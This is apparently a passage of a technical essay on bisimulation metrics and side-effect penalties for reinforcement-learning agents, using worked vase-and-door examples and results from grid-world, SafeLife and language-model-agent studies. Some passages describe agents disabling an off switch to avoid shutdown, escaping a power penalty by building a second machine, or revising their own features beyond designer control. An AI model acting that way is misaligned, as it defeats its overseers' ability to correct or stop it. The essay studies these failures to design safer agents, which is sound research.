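Zhang and colleagues tested Deep Bisimulation for Control on simulated robots, such as a walker and a running cheetah, that had to learn from images. Against a plain background, a rival method that learns by reconstructing its images generally did best. When they added coloured circles drifting behind the robot, Deep Bisimulation for Control performed about as well as before, while the other methods began to do worse. With ordinary videos in the background, it did substantially better than the rest. A network trained to reconstruct its images has to store the video, but storing it does not help a network match the metric.

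They also had an agent drive along a simulated highway with 20 other vehicles, under changing light and weather. After 100,000 training steps, it drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the images and 107 for DeepMDP, a related method that learns to predict rewards and next embeddings. Its crashes were less violent than those of the agent that learned directly from images (2,673 against 4,604 on their measure) but more violent than DeepMDP's (1,958). Each method had only three training runs, so I trust the ranking by distance more than the exact margins.

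In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the distances match the metric exactly, the embedding contains the features that causally affect the reward, now or later, and nothing else. In line with this, an encoder trained on a walking task also worked for standing and running. They add that it would not work for picking up objects, because an encoder trained for walking will ignore them. The method was meant to ignore irrelevant details such as clouds, but if a robot is rewarded only for crossing the room, it will ignore the vase too.

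Methods also differ in how they measure distance inside the network. Deep Bisimulation for Control adds up the absolute differences between two embeddings, while other methods compare only the angle between them. *PAMD* (2026) treats the task as fitting one geometry inside another, and argues that the result depends on how compatible the two are. One possible mismatch is in their range. A common angle-based measure, one minus the cosine, can't exceed 2, but bisimulation distances can reach 10 with rewards between 0 and 1 and weights of 1 and 0.9.

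### Collapse and explosion

A network can learn bad distances even when the metric is well defined. Its embeddings can drift further and further apart, which researchers call explosion. The training target includes the network's own estimates, so overestimating the distance between one pair of states raises the target for every pair that leads to it. Castro found that the networks tended to overshoot, and stopped training on a small grid world after 2,500 steps, before this happened.

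The opposite danger is collapse, where the encoder maps everything to nearly the same point. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, analysed both problems. They proved that under a fixed policy no two states can be further apart than

c_R / (1 − c_T) × the largest difference in reward between any two states.

If the agent receives the same reward everywhere, this limit is zero. That often happens when rewards are sparse, meaning zero at most steps. Suppose a robot early in training wanders around the near side and never gets across. It has received only zero rewards, so its data are consistent with a distance of zero between all states. The encoder then learns to ignore whether the door is open, which is information the robot needs to find its first reward.

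The third problem comes from tying the metric to a policy. Echchahed and Castro (2025) explain in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the policy changes throughout training, so the correct distances change too and the embeddings have to be continually adjusted to match. This would make such a distance awkward to use for penalising change, since the measured difference between a whole vase and a broken one could double just because the robot had learned a new route.

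Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong dealt with explosion by limiting the size of the embeddings. To counter collapse, they gave the agent an extra reward for exploring and, like Allen and colleagues, trained the encoder to identify which action led from one state to the next. An encoder that maps every state to the same point can't do this. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Qian, 2025) includes a term of this kind in the metric itself, though its metric compares whole tasks instead of states.

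### A revised reward term and a learned weight

In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a different flaw in the policy-dependent metric, which averages rewards before comparing them. In their example, the agent chooses at random between two actions in each of two states. One action gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1, but the rewards are swapped in the second state. Both states give an average reward of 0.5 and lead to the same place, so the metric puts them at distance zero, even though the agent has to act differently in them to get the reward of 1.

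Their revision draws one action for each state, takes the difference between the two rewards, and only then averages over all such draws. The four equally likely combinations give differences of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the reward gap is now 0.5.

Under this definition, a state can have a nonzero distance from itself. If we compare the first state with itself and draw the two actions independently, we get the same four combinations and the same gap of 0.5. This may be harmless when training an encoder, but a penalty based on this distance would apply to the robot even when nothing in the room had changed.

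The second revision replaces the fixed weights with 1 − c for rewards and c for next states, and lets the program adjust c during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added both revisions to two existing methods, MICo and SimSR, and tested the revised methods on nine image-based control tasks. Their baseline was DrQ-v2, the learning algorithm they had attached these methods to.

| Method | Tasks on which it beat DrQ-v2 | Score on the Reacher Hard task |
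|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 alone | – | 572 |
| With original MICo | 2 of 9 | 307 |
| With original SimSR | 2 of 9 | 95 |
| With revised MICo | 8 of 9 | 963 |
| With revised SimSR | 9 of 9 | 857 |

The first three rows are perhaps more surprising, because adding the older kind of bisimulation training made the agent worse on most tasks. The revisions fixed this, although methods with no bisimulation metric still had the best score on six of the nine tasks. The scores for the bisimulation methods are averages over three training runs, and some vary a lot between runs.

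The learned weight c depends partly on the geometry of the network, so it doesn't measure how much the future ought to matter. MICo and SimSR were tested on the same nine tasks and differ in the distance they use between embeddings. With MICo, c rose on all nine tasks. With SimSR, it rose on some, fell on others, and on others fell and then rose. The program also picks c to make its own distances consistent, and nothing in that procedure keeps c above γ, as the bound on values requires.

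### Predicted rewards for a robot that has found none

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses sparse rewards by replacing the actual rewards in the metric with predictions from a network that outputs a mean and a spread. To compare two states, the program draws a random prediction for each and compares the draws. It keeps the spread above zero, so the draws differ even where every real reward is zero, and the distances can't all collapse to zero.

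They proved that the average distance in a region without rewards is above zero and at most

c_R / (1 − c_T) × 2σ / √π,

where σ is the standard deviation of the prediction error. With σ = 0.1 and weights of 1 and 0.9, the limit is about 1.13.

This keeps the encoder from collapsing, but it doesn't determine which differences matter. If the network predicted a mean of zero everywhere with the same spread, the equation would put every pair of states at exactly this limit. Breaking the vase would count the same as moving a speck of dust, as in the ugly duckling theorem. The distances become informative only when the predictions do, so Liang and colleagues speed up the predictor's learning by training it on the discounted sum of rewards over several steps. That way, one success also improves its training on the states that came before.

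They then use the metric to guide exploration. The program averages a batch of recent experience into an "anchor" and measures how far each state is from it. The agent gets a bonus equal to γ times its new state's distance from the anchor, minus its old state's distance, so moving away from recent experience tends to increase its reward. Bonuses of this form cancel out over time, and they prove that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

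On six simulated robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards, their method had the highest success rate on five. On Push-back it reached 98.4%, compared with 65.0% for the next best method, which also uses a behavioural metric. On the sixth task, closing a box, a simple curiosity bonus did slightly better, with 97.3% to their method's 96.8%. They also tested exploration alone, in mazes with no reward. After 100,000 steps, their agent had visited 87% of one square maze, compared with 71% for the next best method, but in a maze with a bottleneck it led by only 47% to 46%.

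### Predicting the future without a reward

All of these metrics need a reward or a substitute for one. Another approach leaves rewards out and trains a network to predict its own future embeddings. DINO-WM, a planning system of this kind, takes embeddings from a network already trained on a large collection of images and learns how actions change them. To carry out a task, it searches for actions that should bring the embedding close to that of a goal image.

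Such networks tend to keep what Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, call slow features, such as background textures, lighting and camera angle. A wall that looks the same from one moment to the next is easy to predict, so a network can reduce its error by encoding the wall. Toso and colleagues showed that this hurts performance in a maze task. DINO-WM reached the goal in 80% of trials with the background it had trained on, but in only 72% with a slightly different background and 48% with a strong colour gradient, although the maze was the same.

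With an added encoder, trained using a bisimulation loss that has no reward term, the model succeeded in 78% of trials with the original background and at least 76% with every other one. On a task of pushing an object into place, with little training data, it did worse than DINO-WM in the original setting (36% against 48%), but its success rate fell far less when the background changed.

Without the reward term, the equation is d = γ × W, and a distance of zero between all states solves it. Toso and colleagues therefore require the embeddings to vary by a minimum amount. They exempt the direction in which the embeddings already vary most, because in their maze that direction mostly reflected the background and layout. So this method also depends on the designer's judgment about what is irrelevant. The designer bases that judgment on what varies most in the images, and in a room dominated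 by one enormous vase, could end up treating the vase as irrelevant.

Slow features have some use in measuring side effects. A vase that stands untouched on the floor is as easy to predict as the wall behind it, which favors keeping it in the representation of a network like DINO-WM. The same applies to the wallpaper, so the network would still need another way to identify which of the two matters.

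*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph et al., 2024) focuses on what the agent can control. It replaces the reward term in the metric with one learned by working out which action led from one state to the next, so the encoder need not represent the wallpaper. Whether it must represent the vase depends on how the designer describes the robot's actions. In the small room, quick and careful crossings are separate actions, and the encoder needs the vase to tell them apart. In the grid of twelve cells, the encoder could identify every move from the change in the robot's position alone.

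## How do side-effect measures decide what counts as a change?

Bisimulation metrics take their distances from the reward, so they can't protect a vase that the reward leaves out. A *side-effect measure* tries to protect it by adding a separate penalty for change. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put most of the proposals into one formula:

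reward = specified reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The designer has to choose a *baseline*, the state to compare with; a *deviation measure* d, which scores how far the actual state is from the baseline; and a number λ, which sets the penalty per unit of deviation. The deviation measure determines which differences count, but a bad baseline or a bad λ can still lead the robot to break the vase.

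### A vase on a conveyor belt

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a vase on a conveyor belt to compare baselines. The vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt. The robot earns a reward for taking the vase off, and should then leave it alone.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works here because the vase was whole at the start, but it also penalizes the robot for changes it didn't cause. If the belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a customer, the robot has a reason to take the dish away before the customer can eat it.

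The *inaction baseline* is the state that would have followed had the robot never done anything. The customer eats the sushi under this baseline too, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The robot receives a penalty for this deviation at every remaining step, which it can stop by *offsetting*, or putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

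*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids offsetting with a *stepwise inaction baseline*, which replaces only the robot's latest action with doing nothing. The robot is penalized once for lifting the vase and is not penalized for leaving it alone afterwards. To catch delayed effects, such as those of putting a vase on the belt, a program simulates what would happen if the robot took the action and then did nothing more, and what would happen if it did nothing from the start of that step.

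This baseline also has a drawback. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot shuts the door behind it. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it later shuts the door. Once it is outside, the vase would break if it did nothing, so shutting the door doesn't reduce the penalty. The paper therefore recommends the ordinary inaction baseline. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved, because a good baseline would let the robot undo the means to its task (the open door) but not the result (the rescued vase).

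### Lists of variables and lists of permitted changes

Everything an AI system does moves particles around, so a deviation measure has to ignore most differences. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose to do this with a very long list of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call the idea "twenty billion questions". Two worlds count as the same if they agree on every item, so the list is a state abstraction. One version of the penalty is

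R = max over worlds w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

where V_w is the list of values in world w, X means that the AI was turned on, and ¬X means that it wasn't. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any combination of values.

The individual variables need not matter to anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that a powerful system could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. The designer has to leave out anything tied directly to the AI, such as its electricity consumption.

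In a small, predictable world this formula is blunt. If the list contains only the vase and the door, breaking the vase takes the probability of "vase broken, door shut" from 0 to 1, so the penalty is 1. Opening the door also scores 1, and so does doing both. If we add the dust to the list, so does stirring a single cell. All the discrimination comes from the choice of variables. (Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work.)

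Choosing variables by physical size doesn't help. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of these measures, describes an AI whose actions push the Earth very slightly off balance, so that the planets are in quite different positions a billion years later. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

A designer can instead list the allowed changes. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, called this *whitelisting* in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018). The agent divides what it observes into objects and estimates the probability that each object belongs to each class. When an action shifts probability from one class to another, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the shift, unless the change is on the list. If the list contains only "shut door becomes open door", the agent can open the door without penalty but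 is penalized for turning a vase into shards, even though the designer never mentioned vases.

A vase missing from the list of variables has no protection, whereas a harmless change missing from the whitelist only makes the agent too cautious. But whitelisting still needs a set of classes, and it can't penalise a change within a class. It probably wouldn't penalise stirring up dust, which isn't an obvious object. TurnTrout notes that it wouldn't penalise passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive either. The agent may also be "clingy", preventing other people from making changes that aren't on the list.

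TurnTrout tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, adding noise to the agent's recognition of objects. An ordinary learning agent broke over 80 vases. With reasonable amounts of noise, the agent with the whitelist completed every grid world without a side effect.

### Counting the states that are out of reach

The *relative reachability* measure, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs no list of variables or objects. It penalises the robot for putting states out of reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

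R(x; y) = expected value of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the robot needs to get from x to y if it takes the best route. With γ = 1, this is simply the chance of ever getting there. If s is the actual state and s′ the baseline, the deviation is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × sum over states x of max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

We can calculate this for the vase and the door. If we ignore the robot's position, there are four states, and we assume the robot can both open and shut the door. From the baseline, with the vase whole and the door shut, it can reach all four. After breaking the vase, it can reach only the two in which the vase is broken. With γ = 1, each of the two lost states counts as 1, so d = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Opening the door scores 0 because the robot can still reach all four states.

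With γ = 0.9, delays count as well. If breaking the vase and moving the door each take one step, breaking the vase scores 0.475. Opening the door scores 0.0475 because two of the states now take one more step to reach.

Adding the dust to the description changes little as long as the dust can settle again. With γ = 1, the robot can stir all eleven cells and still score 0. But if stirred dust never settles, stirring one cell puts half of all states out of reach and scores 0.5, the same as breaking the vase. The measure depends on whether the robot can put something back, regardless of whether anyone would want it back. It also depends on which states the model contains, and researchers disagree about how much such measures depend on the choice of description.

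The score also levels off as more vases break. Each broken vase halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so one broken vase scores 0.5, two score 0.75 and a hundred score almost 1. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) avoid this with a different measure of irreversibility. They let an agent act at random and train a function of the state to increase, on average, as time passes. Breaking a vase raises the function because random actions break vases but hardly ever mend them. A hundred broken vases raised it about a hundred times as much as one. The penalty is proportional to each rise, so computing it doesn't require simulating what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

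### Counting the goals that are harder to reach

Reaching a particular state is only one kind of goal. The *attainable utility* of a goal is how well the agent could achieve it from a given state, and Turner and colleagues penalise changes in this quantity. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, each with its own Q-values. With ∅ for doing nothing,

penalty(s, a) = sum over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

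scale(s) = sum over i of Q_i(s, ∅)

and the agent maximises the specified reward minus λ × penalty/scale. They call the method *attainable utility preservation*.

Suppose the designer picks three auxiliary rewards. After each step, the first gives 1 if the vase is whole, the second if the door is open, and the third if the door is shut. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values for doing nothing at the start are 10, 9 and 10, since the robot can't collect the second reward until it has opened the door. The scale is their sum, 29. Breaking the vase reduces the first value to 0 and doesn't change the others, so the penalty is 10/29, or about 0.34. Opening the door raises the second value by 1 and lowers the third by 1, so the penalty is 2/29, or about 0.07. If the designer had picked only the two door rewards, there would be no penalty for breaking the vase.

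Turner and colleagues set the rewards at random, giving each state a value between 0 and 1. They reasoned that breaking things interferes with many goals at once, probably including the one the designer should have specified.

They also penalise gains, because a penalty on losses alone would allow a robot to disable its off switch. When somebody is about to switch the robot off, disabling the switch increases what the robot can achieve for almost every goal.

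Krakovna and colleagues showed that both measures are weighted sums of differences in value:

d(s; s′) = sum over x of w_x × f( V_x(s′) − V_x(s) )

| Measure | What x ranges over | Weight w_x | What f does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Every state, valued by how easily the agent can reach it | 1 / number of states | Keeps losses and sets gains to 0 |
| Attainable utility | Every auxiliary reward | 1 / number of rewards | Counts losses and gains alike |

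The values V_x describe what the robot itself can do. Naiff and Goel explain that this leaves a loophole in any penalty on gaining power, because the robot could build a second machine whose abilities aren't included in the sum.

The 2020 paper on future tasks offers a reason for counting lost states at all, which is that somebody may want them later. It gives the agent a bonus for being able to carry out an unknown second task, starting from wherever the first one ended:

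bonus(s, s′) = β × D × sum over tasks i of F(i) × V_i(s, s′)

Here F(i) is the probability of task i, β sets the importance of future tasks, and D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and each state is equally likely to be the goal.

A simple bonus for keeping options open would again encourage the robot to take the sushi. So Krakovna and colleagues give credit for a task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable from the baseline. If actions are deterministic and the goal is n steps from the actual state and n′ steps from the baseline, then V_i is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The relative reachability penalty for the same state is γⁿ′ minus V_i. The robot can't change γⁿ′, so maximising the bonus is equivalent to minimising the penalty. In the four-state room with γ = 0.9, the average V_i is 0.9025 if the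 robot does nothing and 0.4275 if it breaks the vase, a difference of 0.475, as before.

The measure depends heavily on the assumption that all states are equally likely goals. Under this assumption, an exact pattern of dust is as likely to be wanted as a whole vase. The paper suggests learning more realistic probabilities from people.

### Tests in small grid worlds

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested these measures mostly in worlds with a few dozen states. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues used the sushi belt, the vase on the belt, and a room where a box blocks the way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. They combined each of the three baselines with relative reachability, attainable utility and *unreachability*, a simpler measure of how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. They trained each combination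 20 times, using the penalty strength that gave the best behaviour.

Unreachability failed the box test with every baseline. The agent ends up on the other side of the box after either push, so neither push can be undone exactly, and both got the maximum penalty. The other two measures passed the box test, but with the starting-state baseline they made the agent take the sushi, and with the inaction baseline most versions made it put the vase back. With the stepwise baseline, both measures passed all three tests.

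Turner and colleagues ran five tests, including one with an off-switch and one with a person in the agent's way. Attainable utility preservation passed all five when the agent could plan ahead with a perfect model. Relative reachability in its original form failed two, because the agent disabled the off-switch and put the rescued vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues attributed these failures to its inaction baseline and its penalty on losses alone, and expected it to pass with the baseline and penalty they had chosen for their own method. The result is therefore better evidence about which baseline to use and whether to penalize gains than about whether to count states or goals. The random rewards still worked well, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in the box test.

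The 2020 paper compared its bonus with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The vase now stood on the shortest path, and a new game had two coins to collect and two boxes in the way. The table gives the average number of unwanted changes per episode.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
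| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the ability to return doesn't help in the last two worlds because the task itself requires irreversible steps. Once the agent picks up a coin, it has lost that reward, so it loses nothing more by jamming a box against a wall. With three coins and three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no added reward.

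### Larger worlds and language-model agents

Exact reachability doesn't scale because it needs a value for every ordered pair of states. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Its worlds have billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can spread.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, using a single auxiliary reward derived from a learned encoding of the agent's observations. It compares this agent with one that had no penalty and one that was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value. It measures side effects by how much each agent disturbed the patterns of green cells, which the task reward ignored.

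In a world where new cells kept appearing at random, their method earned 111% of the unpenalised agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. The agent penalised for every changed cell usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. In a static world where the task was to remove red cells, their method avoided only a quarter of the side effects. The plain penalty did much better there, although it earned less reward. That makes sense, because only the agent changes cells in a static world. The scoring also depends on the researchers' decision that green cells were what mattered.

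More recent work applies such penalties to language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary Q-values with scores from several overseers and adjust λ as the agent works, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents whose favours for one another can damage an absent team's work. A penalty on such damage reduced the rate of harm among favours that were traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the gain came from helping less. Because this penalty targets a specified harm, it doesn't require a general definition of change, but someone must know in advance what the harm will be.

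### When every movement changes the details

Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, meaning that tiny disturbances grow. After any action, the world soon differs in countless details from the world in which the agent did nothing, so the penalty is high for everything except inaction.

Suppose our room is draughty, so that the dust in each of the eleven cells is stirred half the time, and any movement by the robot changes which cells are stirred. Whichever route the robot takes, an average of 5.5 cells will differ from how they would have been if it had stood still. We apply a penalty of λ for each change when the robot arrives, and use the values of the two routes from the original room.

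| Plan | Value of the reward | Expected changes | Better than staying put if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick route | 0.81 | 6.5 | λ is below 0.125 |
| Careful route | 0.66 | 5.5 | λ is below 0.119 |

The careful route scores higher than the quick one only if λ is above 0.154, but at those values staying put scores higher than both, so no value of λ produces the careful route. If the designer starts with a high λ and gradually lowers it, the robot does nothing until λ falls to about 0.125, and then drives through the vase.

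Turner and colleagues had suggested this way of tuning λ, and it seemed to work in their grid worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that the safe range might be very narrow or nonexistent. The problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because an agent with a powerful physics engine can foresee more of the differences its movements will cause.

One reply is to use coarser features. If we leave out the dust, the quick route makes one change and the careful route none, so any λ above 0.154 gives the careful route. Lindner and colleagues doubt this solution because, in chaotic systems such as the weather, a small disturbance can eventually change coarse features too. Their other doubt is that an advanced system may do better by revising its own features, in which case the designer no longer controls how coarse they are.

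Another reply is to compare probabilities instead of particular outcomes. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and so decides the election. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, because many minor things could have changed the result of such a close election. In the draughty room, each cell has a one-half chance of being stirred whether or not the robot moves, so the dust adds nothing to the penalty. The chance that the vase is broken, however, rises from 0 to 1 on the quick route.

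Lindner and colleagues suggest averaging over outside disturbances, then measuring the distance between the probability distribution over states under the robot's actions and the one under the baseline's. In 2021 they knew of no method that did this. The result would still depend on how well the system can predict, because a better model may predict a draught that a simple one treats as random.

### When less change is worse

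The other difficulty would remain even in a perfectly predictable world. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for its rate of production. The designer adds a penalty on the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. Several reactions would make the product, and some of their waste is harmless while some is toxic.

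Suppose two reactions make a product at the same rate, but one releases 1 kilogram of toxic waste an hour and the other releases 10 kilograms of oxygen. The penalties are λ and 10λ, so the system prefers the toxic reaction to the other for every λ above zero, and shuts the plant down if λ is high enough. Coarser features and probabilities don't help, because mass is already a coarse feature and the waste is entirely predictable.

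The remaining reply is to weight deviations by their value. If a kilogram of toxic waste counts as 100 and a kilogram of oxygen as 0, the system chooses the oxygen. The general formula can include such weights as w_x, and Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that designers could learn them from human feedback. The function f can also distinguish good changes from bad ones, whereas a penalty on all change would discourage the plant from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so had no drawbacks.

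But Lindner and colleagues note that the value functions that set these weights would have to be roughly right in every state the system might reach, and that designers can get them wrong in the same ways as the original reward. In their example, the designer doesn't know all the reactions, so a toxic by-product that nobody had thought of might have no weight.

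## Can a side-effect measure avoid depending on the description?

Relative reachability gave breaking the vase a score of 0.5, because the break put two of the four combinations of vase and door out of reach. We can change that score just by describing the vase in more detail.

Suppose the robot can paint an intact vase any of nine colours, and the description now records the colour. Counting the door, there are 9 × 2 = 18 states with an intact vase and 2 with a broken one. Breaking the vase puts 18 of the 20 states out of reach, so with γ = 1 the score is 0.9.

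Now suppose the description ignores colour but distinguishes nine arrangements of the shards, and the robot can push the shards from any arrangement into any other. The vase is intact in 2 states and broken in 18. Breaking it makes only 2 of the 20 states unreachable, so the score is 0.1.

If there are m kinds of intact vase and n kinds of broken vase, and the robot can switch freely between kinds within each group, the score is m/(m + n). A designer can get any fraction between 0 and 1 by choosing which details to record.

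The description can also change how two actions rank. Suppose the door has a catch that holds it open permanently once the robot pushes it. Opening the door then makes half of all states unreachable and scores 0.5 under all three descriptions. If the robot must either break the vase or open the door, it will open the door when we record colours and break the vase when we record shards.

Some of this reflects a real fact about the robot. If we take away the paint but still record the colour, the robot can only ever have a vase of one colour, so breaking it loses 2 of the 20 states and scores 0.1. But the vase's owner has no reason to think the paint makes the breakage nine times worse.

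One repair is to divide the weight of each state we split equally among the new states that replace it. The 18 intact-vase states then have a weight of 1/36 each, and the score returns to 0.5. This works only because we chose the four-state description as the one whose states should start with equal weights.

### Which descriptions have to agree?

A measure has *representation invariance* if it gives the same value under every admissible description of the state, so we need to know which descriptions are admissible. Not all of them can be, because one possible description puts everything into a single state, and under that description nothing ever changes. If it were admissible, an invariant measure would always be zero.

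Alexander Turner, who proposed attainable utility preservation, accepts any ontology that can represent what you care about, as long as it doesn't treat everything as one state (TurnTrout, 2019, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*). On his view, attainable utility captures something about an agent's influence that doesn't depend on the details of the description.

Victoria Krakovna, lead author on the relative reachability work, gave a stricter condition in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. She wants the description to be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in the human reward function. It should distinguish red vases from green ones if people prefer one colour, but it can leave out the exact positions of molecules.

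To compare the two views, we call a reward function the *true reward* if it captures everything people want, and we call a description *admissible* if it distinguishes any two states with different true rewards. Krakovna's condition then leads to the claim that attainable utility is invariant only if we define it over the coarsest admissible description.

### Blue and green vases

Suppose the owner cares whether the vase is intact but not whether it is blue or green. The coarsest admissible description leaves out the colour. We define an auxiliary goal over this description that gives a reward of 1 for each step in which the vase is intact. If we add colour to the description, an intact vase still gives a reward of 1, whether it is blue or green. The robot can achieve exactly as much reward as before, so the penalty stays the same.

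This step has an exception. Suppose half of the vases are blue plastic and half are green glass. The owner likes them equally, so the coarsest description merges them, and a model built on it predicts that a knock breaks the vase half the time. With γ = 0.9, leaving the vase alone is worth 10 and knocking it is worth 5, so the unscaled penalty is 5. If the description includes colour, the penalty is 10 for glass and 0 for plastic.

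The description therefore has to separate states by what can happen from them as well as by their present reward. Dean and Givan's algorithm can do this if it starts from a partition by true reward. It will then keep the colour in this example because the colour predicts what a knock will do.

We can instead define the auxiliary goals over the finer description. A random goal will usually give blue and green vases different rewards, so the result may differ from before. To calculate the difference, we leave out the door and have each goal assign every state a random reward between 0 and 1. If delays hardly count, the robot can go to the best state within reach and stay there. With k states within reach, the reward of the best one averages k/(k + 1).

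If the description has one kind of intact vase and one kind of broken vase, the robot can get 2/3 on average before the breakage and 1/2 after it. It loses 1/6, which is a quarter of what it could get by doing nothing. If the description instead distinguishes nine arrangements of shards, the robot can get 10/11 before and 9/10 after, so it loses only 1%.

| What the description records | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, random goals |
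|---|---|---|
| Whether the vase is intact | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Also nine colours of intact vase | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Also nine arrangements of shards | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Attainable utility with random goals depends on the description even more than relative reachability does. Its scores in the last two rows differ by a factor of 45, compared with 9 for reachability.

A goal that rewards blue vases can't be stated in a description that leaves out colour, so it can't be part of a measure that works the same way under every admissible description. The claim is therefore right, including the word "only", but the restriction is on the goals, each of which has to ignore the differences that people don't care about. Relative reachability can meet the same condition if it counts sets of states, such as "any state with an intact vase", instead of single states.

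Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that a measure protects anything. A measure whose only goal concerns the door is invariant, but it assigns no penalty to breaking the vase.

The penalty also depends on the units of the goals. Overman and Bayati point out that multiplying an auxiliary reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change its meaning, which is why the penalty has a scaling term, but the scaling only partly helps. In the earlier example with one goal for the vase and two for the door, the penalty was 10/29 for breaking the vase and 2/29 for opening the door. If we multiply the vase reward by ten, the penalties become 100/119 and 2/119. The penalty for breaking the vase is now 50 times the penalty for opening the door instead of 5 times, although the robot's plans rank the same under each goal as before.

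One guarantee does hold for every goal. Turner and colleagues proved in 2020 that if an agent can get from one state to another and back, and the longer of the two trips takes k steps, then for any reward between 0 and 1 the values of the two states differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the largest possible value is 10. If the robot can repaint the vase in one step and undo it in one step, the difference in value is at most 1, whichever colours a goal favours. Changes that the robot can quickly undo therefore get a small penalty under any set of goals. But "undo" means returning to exactly the same state, so if the description includes dust that never settles again, the robot can't return and the guarantee no longer applies.

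### Do we need to know what people value first?

The coarsest admissible description depends on the true reward. A designer who knew the true reward could give it to the robot, which would then avoid the vase without any penalty for side effects. riceissa raised this objection in a comment on TurnTrout's essay, arguing that if an AI system needs a detailed understanding of human values to tell which actions have a high impact, then measuring impact has to wait for progress on learning values, and it isn't clear what the measure adds after that.

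Finding the coarsest description exactly is hard because the designer would need to know exactly how the owner trades off one object against another. Suppose the room also holds a bowl that the owner values as much as the vase. "Vase whole, bowl broken" and "vase broken, bowl whole" then have the same true reward, so the coarsest description may merge them. If the owner values the bowl even slightly more, the description has to keep them separate.

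In practice, a designer could accept a description somewhat finer than the coarsest, one that records the vase and the bowl separately. Choosing it takes much less knowledge than writing a full reward function, which could need a separate number for each of the 98,304 states in our original room. But the designer still has to find out whether each of the room's fourteen features matters, which takes fourteen yes-or-no answers.

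Krakovna accepts most of the objection. On AXRP she said an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. In an example she cited from Stuart Armstrong, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This is harmless if the water is ordinary but may matter if the water is special, and whether it is special can be determined only from human preferences. But she didn't think independence from values was very important in itself. A separate impact term, even a learned one, may be easier for people to inspect than a single reward function that mixes everything together.

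Another reply is that the auxiliary goals don't have to be exactly right. Matthew Barnett argued in the comments on TurnTrout's essay that an AI system optimising a slightly wrong reward might cause a catastrophe, while slightly wrong auxiliary goals probably wouldn't. In the original experiments, preserving the ability to pursue randomly chosen goals tended to preserve the ability to pursue the correct goal, even when the correct goal wasn't one of those chosen.

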